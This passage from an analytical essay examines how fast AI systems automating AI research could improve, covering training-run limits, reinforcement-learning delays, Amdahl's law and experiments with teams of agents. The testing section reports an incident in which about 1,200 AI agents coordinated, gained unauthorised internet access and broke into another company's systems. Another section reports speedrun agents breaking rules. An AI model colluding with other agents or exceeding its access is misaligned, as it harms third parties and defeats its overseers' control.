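One set of experiments started with a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Another model, called the Retro Transformer, had four components reverted at once: the activation function, the normalization, the encoding of word positions and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the four separate gains predicts a combined gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was only 1.33. For all the tested changes since the LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

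Gundlach and colleagues measured the separate gains by removing parts from a finished design, which suggests that the improvements strengthen each other, rather than interfering with each other or doing the same job twice. Suppose an old design takes 100 hours to train, a new one with parts A and B takes 50, and removing either part from the new design raises the time to 90. Each part then appears to give a 1.8-fold gain, and multiplying the two predicts a 3.24-fold gain, although the true combined gain is twofold. Adding either part alone to the old design would cut the time only from 100 hours to 90, a 1.11-fold gain, so each part helps much more when the other is already there.

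Gundlach and colleagues suggest a similar explanation with an analogy. A Ford Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than in the original Model T, because the other parts no longer fit it. Their results are evidence that some AI improvements depend on others, but they don't show how long the chains of dependence are. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the tests used very small models and because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted trends gives a combined gain of 2.7 for the four components, much closer to the prediction.

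The largest gains depended on the scale of training. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a stricter one. The other important change was a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. The earlier rule, from 2020, was wrong partly because it was based on small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, on a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023. This estimate is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million weights. When they varied the difference between the transformer and LSTM trends by 25 percent, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, though the two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

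Some steps must wait for more computing power, and adding researchers can't remove that wait. A method may look mediocre or even harmful in small tests and show its value only in a large training run, so researchers can't learn its value until they have enough computing power for one. *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026) describes a small case in which some changes to a model's design helped only in longer runs. Even a method known to be good may have to wait. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only as long as there is enough computing power for training to use them. A sudden leap in algorithms would then have a limited effect until developers had more computing power.

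Most improvements probably don't depend strongly on scale. Gundlach saw no strong dependence in the speedrun, where the gains were similar for the small and medium models. AI researchers could find many such improvements by running short experiments in parallel. The rare changes that matter most at large scale are more likely to need a sequence of larger and larger tests.

### The case for skipping layers

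A general AI model can write code, test it, review it and plan the next experiment, with only its instructions changing. If the next model is good enough at all four, a single round automates four layers of work, and the model could also take on layers that appear later. Earlier software automation went one layer at a time because people had to build a separate tool for each kind of work. An assembler, for example, can't test a program. With a general model, the number of sequential rounds would be the number of times the model itself has to improve, which could be once or twice.

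The speedrun provides some evidence for this. As of April 2026, METR had found four records that credited an AI agent, and teams had built all four agents specifically for machine-learning research. A month later the company Prime Intellect reported that general coding agents, Codex and Claude, had run about 10,000 experiments on the speedrun's optimizer track and beaten the human baseline. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that the specialised engineering had already become less necessary.

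Some steps might be unnecessary. Patel argues that AI companies mainly care whether a new method works and have little interest in theory for its own sake. Current systems are good at trying many things persistently and connecting ideas from different fields, as their recent results in mathematics show. If these abilities are enough to keep improving AI, nobody has to automate the ability to ask profound new questions first.

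### Learning the missing skills

With a general system, developers don't have to engineer each skill separately, but the system still has to learn each one. Suppose today's model can write and review code but chooses experiments badly. Developers train a second model that chooses them well. It runs much more ambitious experiments but is poor at predicting which small-scale results will hold at full scale. Developers may need the records of those experiments to train a third model that predicts this well. In that case, acquiring the two skills takes two rounds, even though all three models are general systems.

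Researchers tend to expect AI systems to acquire at least some skills late. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder. Two participants thought AI systems would have little trouble producing ideas but would find it harder to tell good ones from bad. One participant, however, expected human time to stop being a constraint once AI systems passed a certain threshold.

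The speedrun agents had similar weaknesses. Prime Intellect's staff had to step in when agents broke the rules or spent too long on one method. The agents also overlooked an initial instruction to keep improving on each new record, and repeating it made a large difference. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people give better value for money than AI. Its early estimate for the speedrun was between 0 and 3,000 dollars. Each further 1 percent improvement then cost very roughly 2,500 dollars in human labour, so agents were better value for about one such improvement at most. These results don't show how many rounds it would take to develop the missing skills, because one better model might acquire all of them.

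We could test this by looking at new model releases. Anthropic, for example, could report which of the kinds of work in its R&D Automation Index each new model takes over. If a single release made AI much better at coding, reviewing, choosing experiments and judging results, without a special harness for any of them, that would suggest steps can be skipped. If models took over the work a few kinds at a time over many releases, that would support the reply, especially if developers could show that they had needed one release to train the next. If they hadn't needed it, some skills might just be harder, and more training could have produced them all at once.

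Another test, proposed by Trammell, would give increasing numbers of agents the same research problem for a fixed period. Suppose 10,000 agents got as far on the speedrun in one day as 100 agents did in 100 days. The larger group's improvements could then have required very few sequential steps that each took more than a few hours. If the larger group stalled while the smaller one kept improving, the cause could be a long chain of dependent steps or poor coordination among the agents. The test would also have to start from the latest record, because agents may already know the published improvements and would otherwise seem to skip steps that other people had already taken.

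## How long one round of improvement takes

How long a round of AI improvement takes depends on what is being improved. Ord's examples range from seconds for a better harness, to months for better pretraining, to decades for a successor to today's chip-printing technology. Whether the process could finish in days therefore depends on how much the fast rounds can achieve and how much AI systems can shorten the slow ones.

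### From chip factories to harnesses

The slowest loop requires new chip-making equipment. Ord's example of a loop that takes decades is replacing extreme ultraviolet light, which manufacturers use to print the finest features of advanced chips. AI systems can avoid the wait for new equipment by designing better chips for existing factories, but manufacturing and installing those chips still typically takes years, as Chan and colleagues note. Very large purchases take even longer, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time.

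Pretraining a new model on existing chips takes months. Chan and colleagues estimate three months or more for a training run, based on Epoch AI's study of 38 large language models released after 2020, which found that training times had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Besides the training run, a full round includes the experiments that settle the design and the tests that follow.

Post-training is usually faster because it starts from a model that already exists. In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson noted in their Forethought report on ASARA that post-training was still far shorter than pretraining, although it was becoming longer and more important. It is rarely a single step, however. According to *State of play of AI progress*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, developers train many successive versions of a model, and sometimes merge them, to add new abilities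 without damaging old ones. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, which would give outsiders much better figures for both.

Changes to the harness are the fastest. A model can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, which is the time Ord gives for this loop. But a round should produce an improvement, so it has to include testing the new instructions on some tasks. If those tasks take an hour, the round takes about an hour too.

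### Why more chips can't shorten training indefinitely

Updates to a model's weights have to happen one after another, so the length of a training run is the number of updates multiplied by the time each one takes. A run of a million updates at five seconds each lasts 58 days. It could finish within a day only if each update took less than a tenth of a second. Developers can use extra chips to reduce the number of updates or to make each one faster, but both methods have limits.

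To reduce the number of updates, developers let each one learn from a larger batch of examples. The training algorithm averages over the batch to estimate which way to shift the weights, and a larger batch gives a more accurate estimate. The error shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so a hundred times as many examples make the estimate ten times as accurate. Even a perfect estimate is good only near the current weights, which limits how far one update can safely move them. A common approximation for the number of updates S needed with batch size B is

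S = S_min × (1 + B_c / B),

where S_min is the smallest number of updates that could work and B_c is the batch size at which a run needs twice that number. Increasing the batch from B_c to nine times B_c cuts the number of updates from 2 × S_min to about 1.11 × S_min. The developer processes five times as many examples in total to save 44 percent of the updates, and no batch size can bring the number below S_min.

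Dividing each update among more chips makes the calculation faster, but the chips then have to exchange more data. An Epoch AI article that Longterm Wiki reproduces compares the original transformer, which trained for 12 hours on 8 chips, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained for about two months on around 16,000. The number of chips grew 2,000-fold and the training time about 120-fold. According to the article, the movement of data within and between chips limits how many chips can usefully share a run of fixed length. A signal needs at least a microsecond to cross 300 metres, and these delays add up because a network's calculations happen in a fixed order and the chips have to exchange results many times in each update. Past some point, adding chips leaves each of them waiting for data most of the time.

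These limits depend on the design of the model, the training algorithm and the chips. Because of them, a developer can't turn a two-month run into a one-hour run by renting more chips, but better algorithms could need far fewer updates.

### Waiting for long tasks to end

Reinforcement learning adds another delay, because the evaluator often can't score an attempt until it is over. Suppose a model is learning to do small research projects that take it eight hours each. If every update waits for a full set of attempts, 200 successive updates take 200 × 8 = 1,600 hours, or 67 days. Running a million attempts at once would provide more data for each update, but each update would still have to wait eight hours.

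A faster model would shorten each task. If the model spends six of the eight hours working and two waiting for a program to finish, making the model ten times faster reduces the task to 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 hours. The 200 updates then take 22 days. The total falls by a factor of three instead of ten because the program still takes two hours.

Developers can also overlap the attempts. They might start a new set every two hours, so that four sets run at once. The first update would come after eight hours and the other 199 would follow at two-hour intervals, for a total of 406 hours, or about 17 days. Overlapping the attempts and using a faster model would together reduce the total to five and a half days.

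| Arrangement | Length of each task | Time between updates | Time for 200 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each update waits for a new set of attempts | 8 hours | 8 hours | 67 days |
| Model works ten times faster | 2.6 hours | 2.6 hours | 22 days |
| Four sets of attempts overlap | 8 hours | 2 hours | 17 days |
| Faster model and overlapping sets | 2.6 hours | 39 minutes | 5.5 days |

In this example, overlapping means that each set of attempts comes from a version of the model that is three updates out of date by the time the set finishes. The algorithm is then partly correcting mistakes that the current model might no longer make, so it may need more than 200 updates. With too much overlap, the extra updates would cancel out the time saved.

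The tasks may also get longer. Once a model can reliably do eight-hour projects, it has less to learn from them, and its developers may want to train it on projects that take a week. 200 updates on week-long tasks would take almost four years if they ran one after another. To avoid this, developers would break the projects into parts, score partial progress, or hope that skills from short projects carry over to long ones. But if some skills show only in the final result of a long project, reinforcement learning on those skills will still be slow.

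### Testing, security and release

Before a company relies on a new model for its research, it has to find out whether the model is better than the old one and safe to use. This takes time partly for technical reasons. To learn whether the model can do research projects of up to six days, like those in the NeurIPS test, the company has to let the model finish them. Running a thousand tests at once would make the result more reliable but wouldn't produce it sooner, though a faster model would.

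Looking for rare failures takes many trials but not necessarily much time, because many copies of a model can be tested in parallel. Anthropic's monitor blocks about one in every 47,000 actions. If a model did something dangerous at that rate, testers would need roughly 141,000 actions for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A thousand copies of the model could each perform 141 of them. Failures that appear only after a system has been running for weeks are harder to find quickly.

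Other delays are optional, because a developer could technically continue without them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before a company uses a new system internally, isolated networks for some tests, and limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Their example of what can go wrong is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately coordinated with one another, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into another company's systems. Ord mentions enforced pauses whenever AI reaches certain capability levels. Measures like these could make a round last weeks or months.

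Competition could shorten each round, because a company that fears losing its lead has a reason to spend less time on checks. The Interconnects essay warns that a model in continuous training would have no time for the usual safety training, but predicts that the industry will adapt. Skipping every test would not be the fastest approach, though, because a company that builds on a flawed model may have to repeat several rounds.

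Releasing a model to the public in stages usually doesn't lengthen a round. Companies use their new models internally first, so the next round can begin before customers get access. A slow release would delay research only if the company needed customer data to improve the next model.

### Feedback from outside the computer

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that practising most kinds of work requires contact with the outside world, which takes time. Programmers have left behind a vast amount of code, so a model can learn programming directly from that code. For most other work, there are only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

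Reed also doubts that simulation can replace experience. A company cannot know how customers will respond to a new product until they see it, and a simulator built from past behaviour may be wrong about what they will want next. Even software has this problem to some extent. Reed notes that the maintainers of the projects behind SWE-bench would reject almost half of the AI-written solutions that the benchmark's automatic graders accept. AI systems trained only against such graders could appear to improve faster than they really did.

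Some of the slow work that Reed describes is labor rather than waiting, and AI systems could speed it up. He cites the company Mechanize, where one engineer typically spends a week building a training environment to fix a single weakness in a model. AI systems could build such environments much faster, and thousands of these systems could work on different weaknesses at the same time. But a product's sales over the next month or a robot's wear after a thousand hours of use would still take just as long to observe.

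Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that better software reduces how much data a model needs, and that reinforcement learning can already produce data better than anything people have written. The article accepts that AI systems would have to create much of their own high-quality data once they passed human level, which would slow them down.

AI may need less outside feedback than Reed suggests to reach the end point used here, which is outperforming the best human experts in nearly every cognitive field. Human experts also learn from limited experience, and a system could surpass a biologist at analysing existing results without running any experiments. Surpassing a skilled negotiator or manager this way would be much harder, because so little of what they do is written down. Reed's argument is therefore much stronger against AI becoming superhuman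 in all these fields within days than against very fast improvement in coding and AI research. It is also a prediction about what models can't learn from existing data, and Reed admits that part of it is a guess.

### Shorter training runs

The three-month length of a training run is partly a choice too. Eth and Davidson point out that developers weigh the value of finishing early against the price of computing power and how fast they expect that price to change. If AI progress became much faster, a model could be out of date before a long run ended, so developers would prefer shorter runs.

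Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are already not worthwhile, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows a longer run, while starting later allows better algorithms and chips. If the amount that a day of training achieves grows at a continuous rate g with the starting date, a run of length L that ends on that date achieves an amount proportional to

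L × e^(−gL),

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 a year and the improvement in chips for a given price at a factor of 1.35. This gives g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 per year and a best length of 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate. If AI researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about a month. At a hundred times the speed, it would be a little over three days.

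This calculation assumes that somebody can find better algorithms at that speed, which is part of the dispute. If researchers need the results of one long run to design the next, they can't get ten times the progress before the runs become shorter.

In an example from Eth and Davidson, training runs take two months and efficiency improves 30-fold. The developer could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. Another 30-fold gain, divided the same way, would cut the next run to less than a week. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that efficiency was doubling about every six months, and at that rate a 30-fold gain takes nearly two and a half years. So runs would become this short quickly only if AI systems had already made research much faster.

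Eth and Davidson conclude that long training runs would probably delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it, because the runs could eventually approach zero length. Ord agrees that they could get much shorter but expects them to reach a minimum length.

Davidson examined the delay further in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note. In its spreadsheet model, a first training run of 100 days makes the explosion last about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months in total unless the other assumptions are extreme. A first run of 30 days makes it last about twice as long, and more than seven months in total. The note's theoretical analysis predicts a smaller delay because it assumes that runs have already become very short before the period the spreadsheet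 covers. Although Davidson thinks a software intelligence explosion is quite possible, retraining alone makes it last well beyond days in his model. But the model assumes that each new generation has to be retrained, which developers might be able to avoid.

### Cheap experiments and repeated post-training

Small experiments are one way to make progress without a long training run. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent in Karpathy's autoresearch project ran 700 experiments in two days, or about one every four minutes. The agent found 20 changes that made a small language model train faster, and together they made a somewhat larger model train 11 percent faster. If every two days brought another 11 percent, training speed would double in about two weeks.

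Such a rate would be hard to keep up. The easiest changes usually come first, and on the NanoGPT speedrun each further gain of 1 percent eventually cost thousands of dollars in human labour. Karpathy's agent had only 630 lines of code to adjust, while the code for training a leading model is far larger. Karpathy called working at that scale "just engineering" and expects swarms of agents to try ideas on small models and move the most promising ones to increasingly large scales.

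Suppose the first test of an idea takes five minutes and each later test needs ten times as much computation on the same chips. Five tests would then take 5 minutes, 50 minutes, 8 hours, three and a half days and 35 days. The last test takes about 90 percent of the total time, so speeding up the early ones saves little. More chips would shorten the large tests, subject to the limits on training described above.

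Researchers could save most of this time by predicting the results of the large tests from the small ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. In the example above, a test a thousandth the size of the largest would take 50 minutes. Such predictions work well for familiar designs, but less well for changes like the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale and was easy to underestimate in small tests.

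A developer can improve a model through repeated post-training, without a new pretraining run. The developer trains the model's skills with reinforcement learning, uses the improved model to write better tasks and evaluators, and trains the same model again. Chan and colleagues write that it is unclear how much repeating this can improve the model.

Past gains from this kind of work have been large. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement to post-training, instructions or harnesses often helped as much in a particular field as multiplying training compute by five, and occasionally by a hundred. They also cite an estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals more than a year and a half of progress in pretraining. But each improvement in the analysis applied to particular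 fields, and people took years to find them all.

Ord expects that the shortest loops will soon stop producing improvements if nothing else changes. An agent that keeps redesigning its own harness might improve for a while, but a better harness can only help the unchanged underlying model use the abilities it already has. Ord gives no measurements to support this judgement. The argument is more convincing for harnesses than for post-training, which changes the weights and can teach a model new skills.

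Short loops could therefore produce large gains within days in fields where software can score the results, particularly if nobody has yet tried hard to improve an existing model there. The gains would probably shrink as the model approached the limit of what it could learn. A newly pretrained model might then allow further gains, so thousands of fast rounds could take place between a few slow ones. The whole process could finish in days only if the fast rounds reached the end point without a new model, or made pretraining far faster than it is now.

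## What many AI researchers working in parallel can speed up

Once AI systems can do a researcher's job, a company can run as many of them as its chips allow, possibly the equivalent of millions of people. The time they save depends on how much of the work they can divide and how well they combine the results.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which Anthropic applies to human review, also applies to parallel research. The computer architect Gene Amdahl presented it in 1967 for programs that run on many processors, where the parts that must run in sequence set the limit. If a share s of the work is serial and N researchers divide the rest evenly, they finish faster than a single researcher by a factor of

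speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. *The 20x Ceiling*, a post on the blog *just a tourist*, gives the example of a task that is 5 percent serial, where the limit is 20. At that limit, a year of research takes about 18 days. Much of the gain comes early, since 19 researchers are already ten times as fast as one, while a thousand are 19.6 times as fast.

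Fitting a year of research into three days requires a 122-fold speed-up, so less than 3/365 of the work, or about 0.8 percent, can be serial. A year-long project that includes one three-month training run is at least a quarter serial with current tools. Unlimited researchers could make it at most four times as fast, unless they found a way to shorten the run or do without it.

The share of AI research that must happen in sequence is hard to measure. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a research programme that one AI agent ran over several weeks. For about 90 percent of that time, the agent's experiments were training or queued for chips. If extra agents could speed up only the other 10 percent, the programme would finish at most 1.11 times as fast. But more chips would shorten the queue, and several agents could run different experiments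 at once, so much of the 90 percent may not have needed to happen in sequence.

*AutoScientists* (2026) reports a more direct measurement. A fixed team of agents ran experiments on training a small language model, first on one chip and then on two and four. With four chips, the average time per experiment fell by a factor of 2.18. By Amdahl's law, this implies that about 28 percent of the work is serial and that the speedup can't exceed about 3.6 times, however many chips the team gets. Training took only a few minutes per experiment, and extra chips did not shorten the time the agents spent thinking and handling files.

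Amdahl's law describes the time needed for one fixed project. Extra researchers can also take on other projects at the same time, but only those that don't depend on unfinished work.

### The standard research equation

Economists usually describe the effect of more researchers with a different equation:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, here the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. λ, the stepping-on-toes exponent, is between 0 and 1, and is below 1 when researchers duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, A grows by a smaller percentage each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a version of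 this equation in which L stands for research output from both people and AI.

If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress. At λ = 0.7, it would make progress 1.6 times as fast, and at λ = 0.4 only 1.3 times. With 1,000 times as many researchers, progress would be 1,000^0.7 ≈ 126 times as fast at λ = 0.7, so a year of progress would take about three days. At λ = 0.4, it would be 1,000^0.4 ≈ 16 times as fast, and a year of progress would take about 23 days.

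| Increase in researchers | Amdahl's law, 5% serial | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 times as fast | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 16 | 126 |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 | 251 | 15,849 |

For a thousandfold increase in researchers, Amdahl's law with a 5 percent serial share gives almost the same speed-up as the research equation with λ = 0.4. For a millionfold increase, the equation gives a speed-up more than twelve times as large, because it puts no upper limit on the speed-up. It is hard to tell from historical data which is right, since nobody has increased the number of researchers in a field a millionfold within a few years.

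### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Trammell's main objection to the standard equation is that it sets no upper limit on the speed of research, so enough researchers could reach any speed at once. At λ = 0.7, for example, about 5.5 million times as many researchers could do a year of research in ten minutes. Trammell gives the example of a factory where robots make robots. However many of today's engineers worked on it with today's tools, they couldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over.

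Better tools could make this much faster. With an accurate simulator of the production line, thousands of engineers could test different changes at the same time without interfering with each other. Trammell calls such tools and methods parallelization technology. Another of his examples is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can make good use of more computing power.

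He proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the parallelization technology needed to use them. In simplified form, if P is the amount of research labour that current tools can use at once, the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × min(L, P)^λ × A^(1−β).

Suppose current tools can use at most 100 times today's research labour. At λ = 0.7, research can then speed up at most 25-fold, so a year of research takes about 15 days, whether the company has 100 times as many researchers or a million times as many. To go faster, the company has to raise P. AI researchers can work on that too, but the same limit applies to that work.

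What happens after that depends on how quickly P rises as technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, it never holds research back and the standard result survives.
2. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
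3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Suppose, for example, that λ and β are both 0.5 and that each doubling of A lets a company run four times as many AI researchers. The first doubling takes 180 days, and P limits progress from the start unless it keeps up with the number of researchers.

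| Growth in P with each doubling of A | Second doubling of A | Tenth doubling of A |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, as fast as the number of researchers | 127 days | 8 days |
| Threefold | 147 days | 29 days |
| Twofold, as fast as A itself | 180 days | 180 days |

The usual evidence for an intelligence explosion is that the quality of AI algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it. In the standard model, this implies that progress would accelerate once better algorithms supplied the researchers. Trammell accepts that this evidence is still informative, because in his model too, progress on fixed inputs won't explode if algorithm quality has grown more slowly than inputs. But if quality has grown faster, all three cases are still possible.

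Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held research back more than a shortage of parallelization technology has. This could change if automation increased the number of researchers very suddenly. He claims only that the limit could delay an intelligence explosion, and he notes that researchers have barely studied how large P is or how fast it grows. Using a single P is also a simplification, since a thousand agents may be easy to use for testing different learning rates but very hard to use for deciding what a failed experiment means.

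### AI copies compared with human teams

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and more people have to keep each other informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, while a thousand form 499,500.

A new AI copy needs almost none of the training that a new human researcher does, because it can start with the same weights and background information as an experienced copy. Copies can also share code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell adds that they presumably won't be tempted to leave and start a competing company. For these reasons, he thinks replacing people with AI could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together.

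The copies still have to communicate, which takes some of their effort. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents that built web applications together. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight. In larger teams, each agent processed more because coordination took up more of the work. But the amount of text processed is a measure of cost, and a company in a hurry might accept a higher cost if the larger team finished sooner.

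Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each researcher has a 30 percent chance of overlooking the right approach to a problem. If ten researchers think independently, the chance that all of them overlook it is about six in a million. If ten copies of a model always overlook the same things, the chance remains 30 percent. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers this lack of variety a severe limitation of current AI systems, but expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

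Variety matters most when nobody knows which approach will work. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, concludes that it is worth supporting more approaches at once when each is less likely to succeed and success would bring larger benefits. If each approach has an independent 10 percent chance of success, 22 approaches give a 90 percent chance that at least one works, and another 22 raise it to 99 percent. A single team trying them one at a time might need 22 rounds to reach 90 percent, so running them in parallel can save a great deal of time. But if the 22 approaches come from copies of an AI with the same habits, they may amount to only a few different ideas.

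Copies also duplicate each other's work, even when they share their notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that worked on libexpat, a software library for reading XML files. Two of them chose the same next step and noticed the overlap only afterwards. One then posted a note claiming the next task. The other did that task too, because it would have seen the claim only if it had reread the right note. The shared notes showed what the agents had finished, but didn't reliably show what they were about to do.

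Better organisation reduces this kind of waste. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), teams of agents tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on AI chips. Kernels from agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles took 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time to run than those from agents that explored independently, and 1.3 to 33.9 percent less than those from agents that shared experience but had no special roles. Because the largest reduction was in the second comparison, sharing without roles must have produced a slower kernel than not sharing in at least one of the seven cases, possibly because agents that see each other's results too early all settle on the same approach.

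More copies also can't always make up for lower ability. Tadepalli points out that in the standard equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so his own model divides research into tasks, of which AI can do a share α and people have to do the rest. Even unlimited copies can then raise research output only by a factor of

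(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61. Unlimited copies of a system that can do half the tasks then raise output about sixfold, and copies of one that can do 90 percent raise it about 370-fold. If σ were zero, so that plenty of one task could never make up for too little of another, the formula would reduce to Amdahl's law, with the human share of the work in place of the serial share.

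In Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), AI's effect on a field likewise depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The limit from tasks AI can't do would disappear once AI could replace every remote research worker, and the days are counted from that point. Limits from experiments that must run one after another would remain, but Tadepalli's model leaves them out.

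### Experiments with different numbers of agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with teams of agents on six kinds of tasks. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations, with the same total computing budget for teams and single agents. On financial analysis, the best kind of team scored 81 percent higher than a single agent, because different agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and made the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although both steps were trivial, and used much of its computing budget on messages between agents.

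When agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them, the average success rate was 37 percent, compared with 47 percent for a single agent. Teams that discussed their answers or had a coordinator did about as well as the single agent on average.

Kim and colleagues also found that coordination grew faster than team size, with the total number of turns (steps in which an agent thinks and responds) rising roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7. Their formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for one. Even if the ten agents worked simultaneously, each would take about 16 turns, more than twice as many as an agent working alone. The ten-agent figure is extrapolated from small teams, though, and each turn may be shorter than a lone agent's. In a separate test with up to nine agents, one of Google's models did best with seven,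 and a stronger model did best with fewer.

The study kept the total budget fixed, so each agent in a larger team got a smaller share. It tested whether a budget achieves more when it is divided among more agents. The results provide little evidence about how much sooner a company could finish by paying for more computing power, which is what matters for whether the research could take only days.

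In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small company, in which a chief executive agent can hire up to eight specialists. They rewarded the whole group for its result and set a deadline that made parallel work worthwhile. Across 12 benchmarks, these groups reached about the same average score as a single agent that used the same amount of text, in roughly a third of the estimated time. If nine agents are three times as fast as one, Amdahl's law implies that about a quarter of the work is serial, counting coordination.

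The advantage varied a lot by task. Groups scored 39.0 percent on difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8 percent for a single agent in its normal mode, but did no better on coding benchmarks. On long tasks, the groups started more slowly because they first had to hire and plan, but those with two or four specialists overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same set-up without this training, each did worse than a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks. This suggests that training in cooperation is a kind of parallelization technology, which developers may be able to use to raise P.

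The largest comparison so far is *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research. It gave agents six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. With no coordinator, each agent claimed a piece of work, told the others, and merged the finished work into a shared copy of the program. On five very large programs, the average share of tests that the rebuilt versions passed rose from 19.3 percent with one agent to 20.7 percent with 8, 26.5 percent with 32 and 28.8 percent with 128.

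Zhan and colleagues also tried 1,024 agents on one of the programs, the document converter pandoc. The 1,024 agents passed 55.1 percent of the tests, compared with 50.9 percent for 128 agents and 33.9 percent for one. Some agents at this scale specialized in merging. An agent with finished code would contact several of them and hand the work to the first that was free, so no single agent became a bottleneck.

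The pandoc results also give a very rough estimate of λ. A team of 128 agents had passed 30 percent of the tests by the half-hour check, while a team of 8 reached that level by the check at an hour and a half. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which gives λ ≈ 0.4. If that held for larger numbers, a thousand times as many agents would be about 16 times as fast. The estimate comes from one program with checks half an hour apart, so the true value could be quite different. It also depends on the agents' coordination tools, which may improve.

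### From software tasks to open-ended research

Rebuilding pandoc is easier to divide among agents than research is. The original program defines what the result should do, and different agents can work on different file formats. In open-ended research, the agents have to find out which parts are worth building, and an early result may make half of the planned work pointless.

Experiments closer to AI research have used much smaller groups. *AutoScientists* projects that its agents, if they ran fully in parallel, would need about 26 working cycles with two agents, 10 with four and 8 with nine. Going from two agents to four saves about 16 cycles, but going from four to nine saves only about two more. These figures leave out the time the agents' experiments take to run on the chips.

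*AI-Supervisor* (2026) reports a test in which one to seven agents looked for gaps in existing research on ten tasks. The average quality score of the gaps was highest with three agents, at 3.39, compared with 2.97 for one and 3.19 for seven. The best gap scored about the same at every group size. Larger groups mainly reported fewer gaps, because more agents had to agree on each one. Requiring agreement can filter out mistakes but may also reject unusual ideas, so the result may reflect this rule more than the number of agents.

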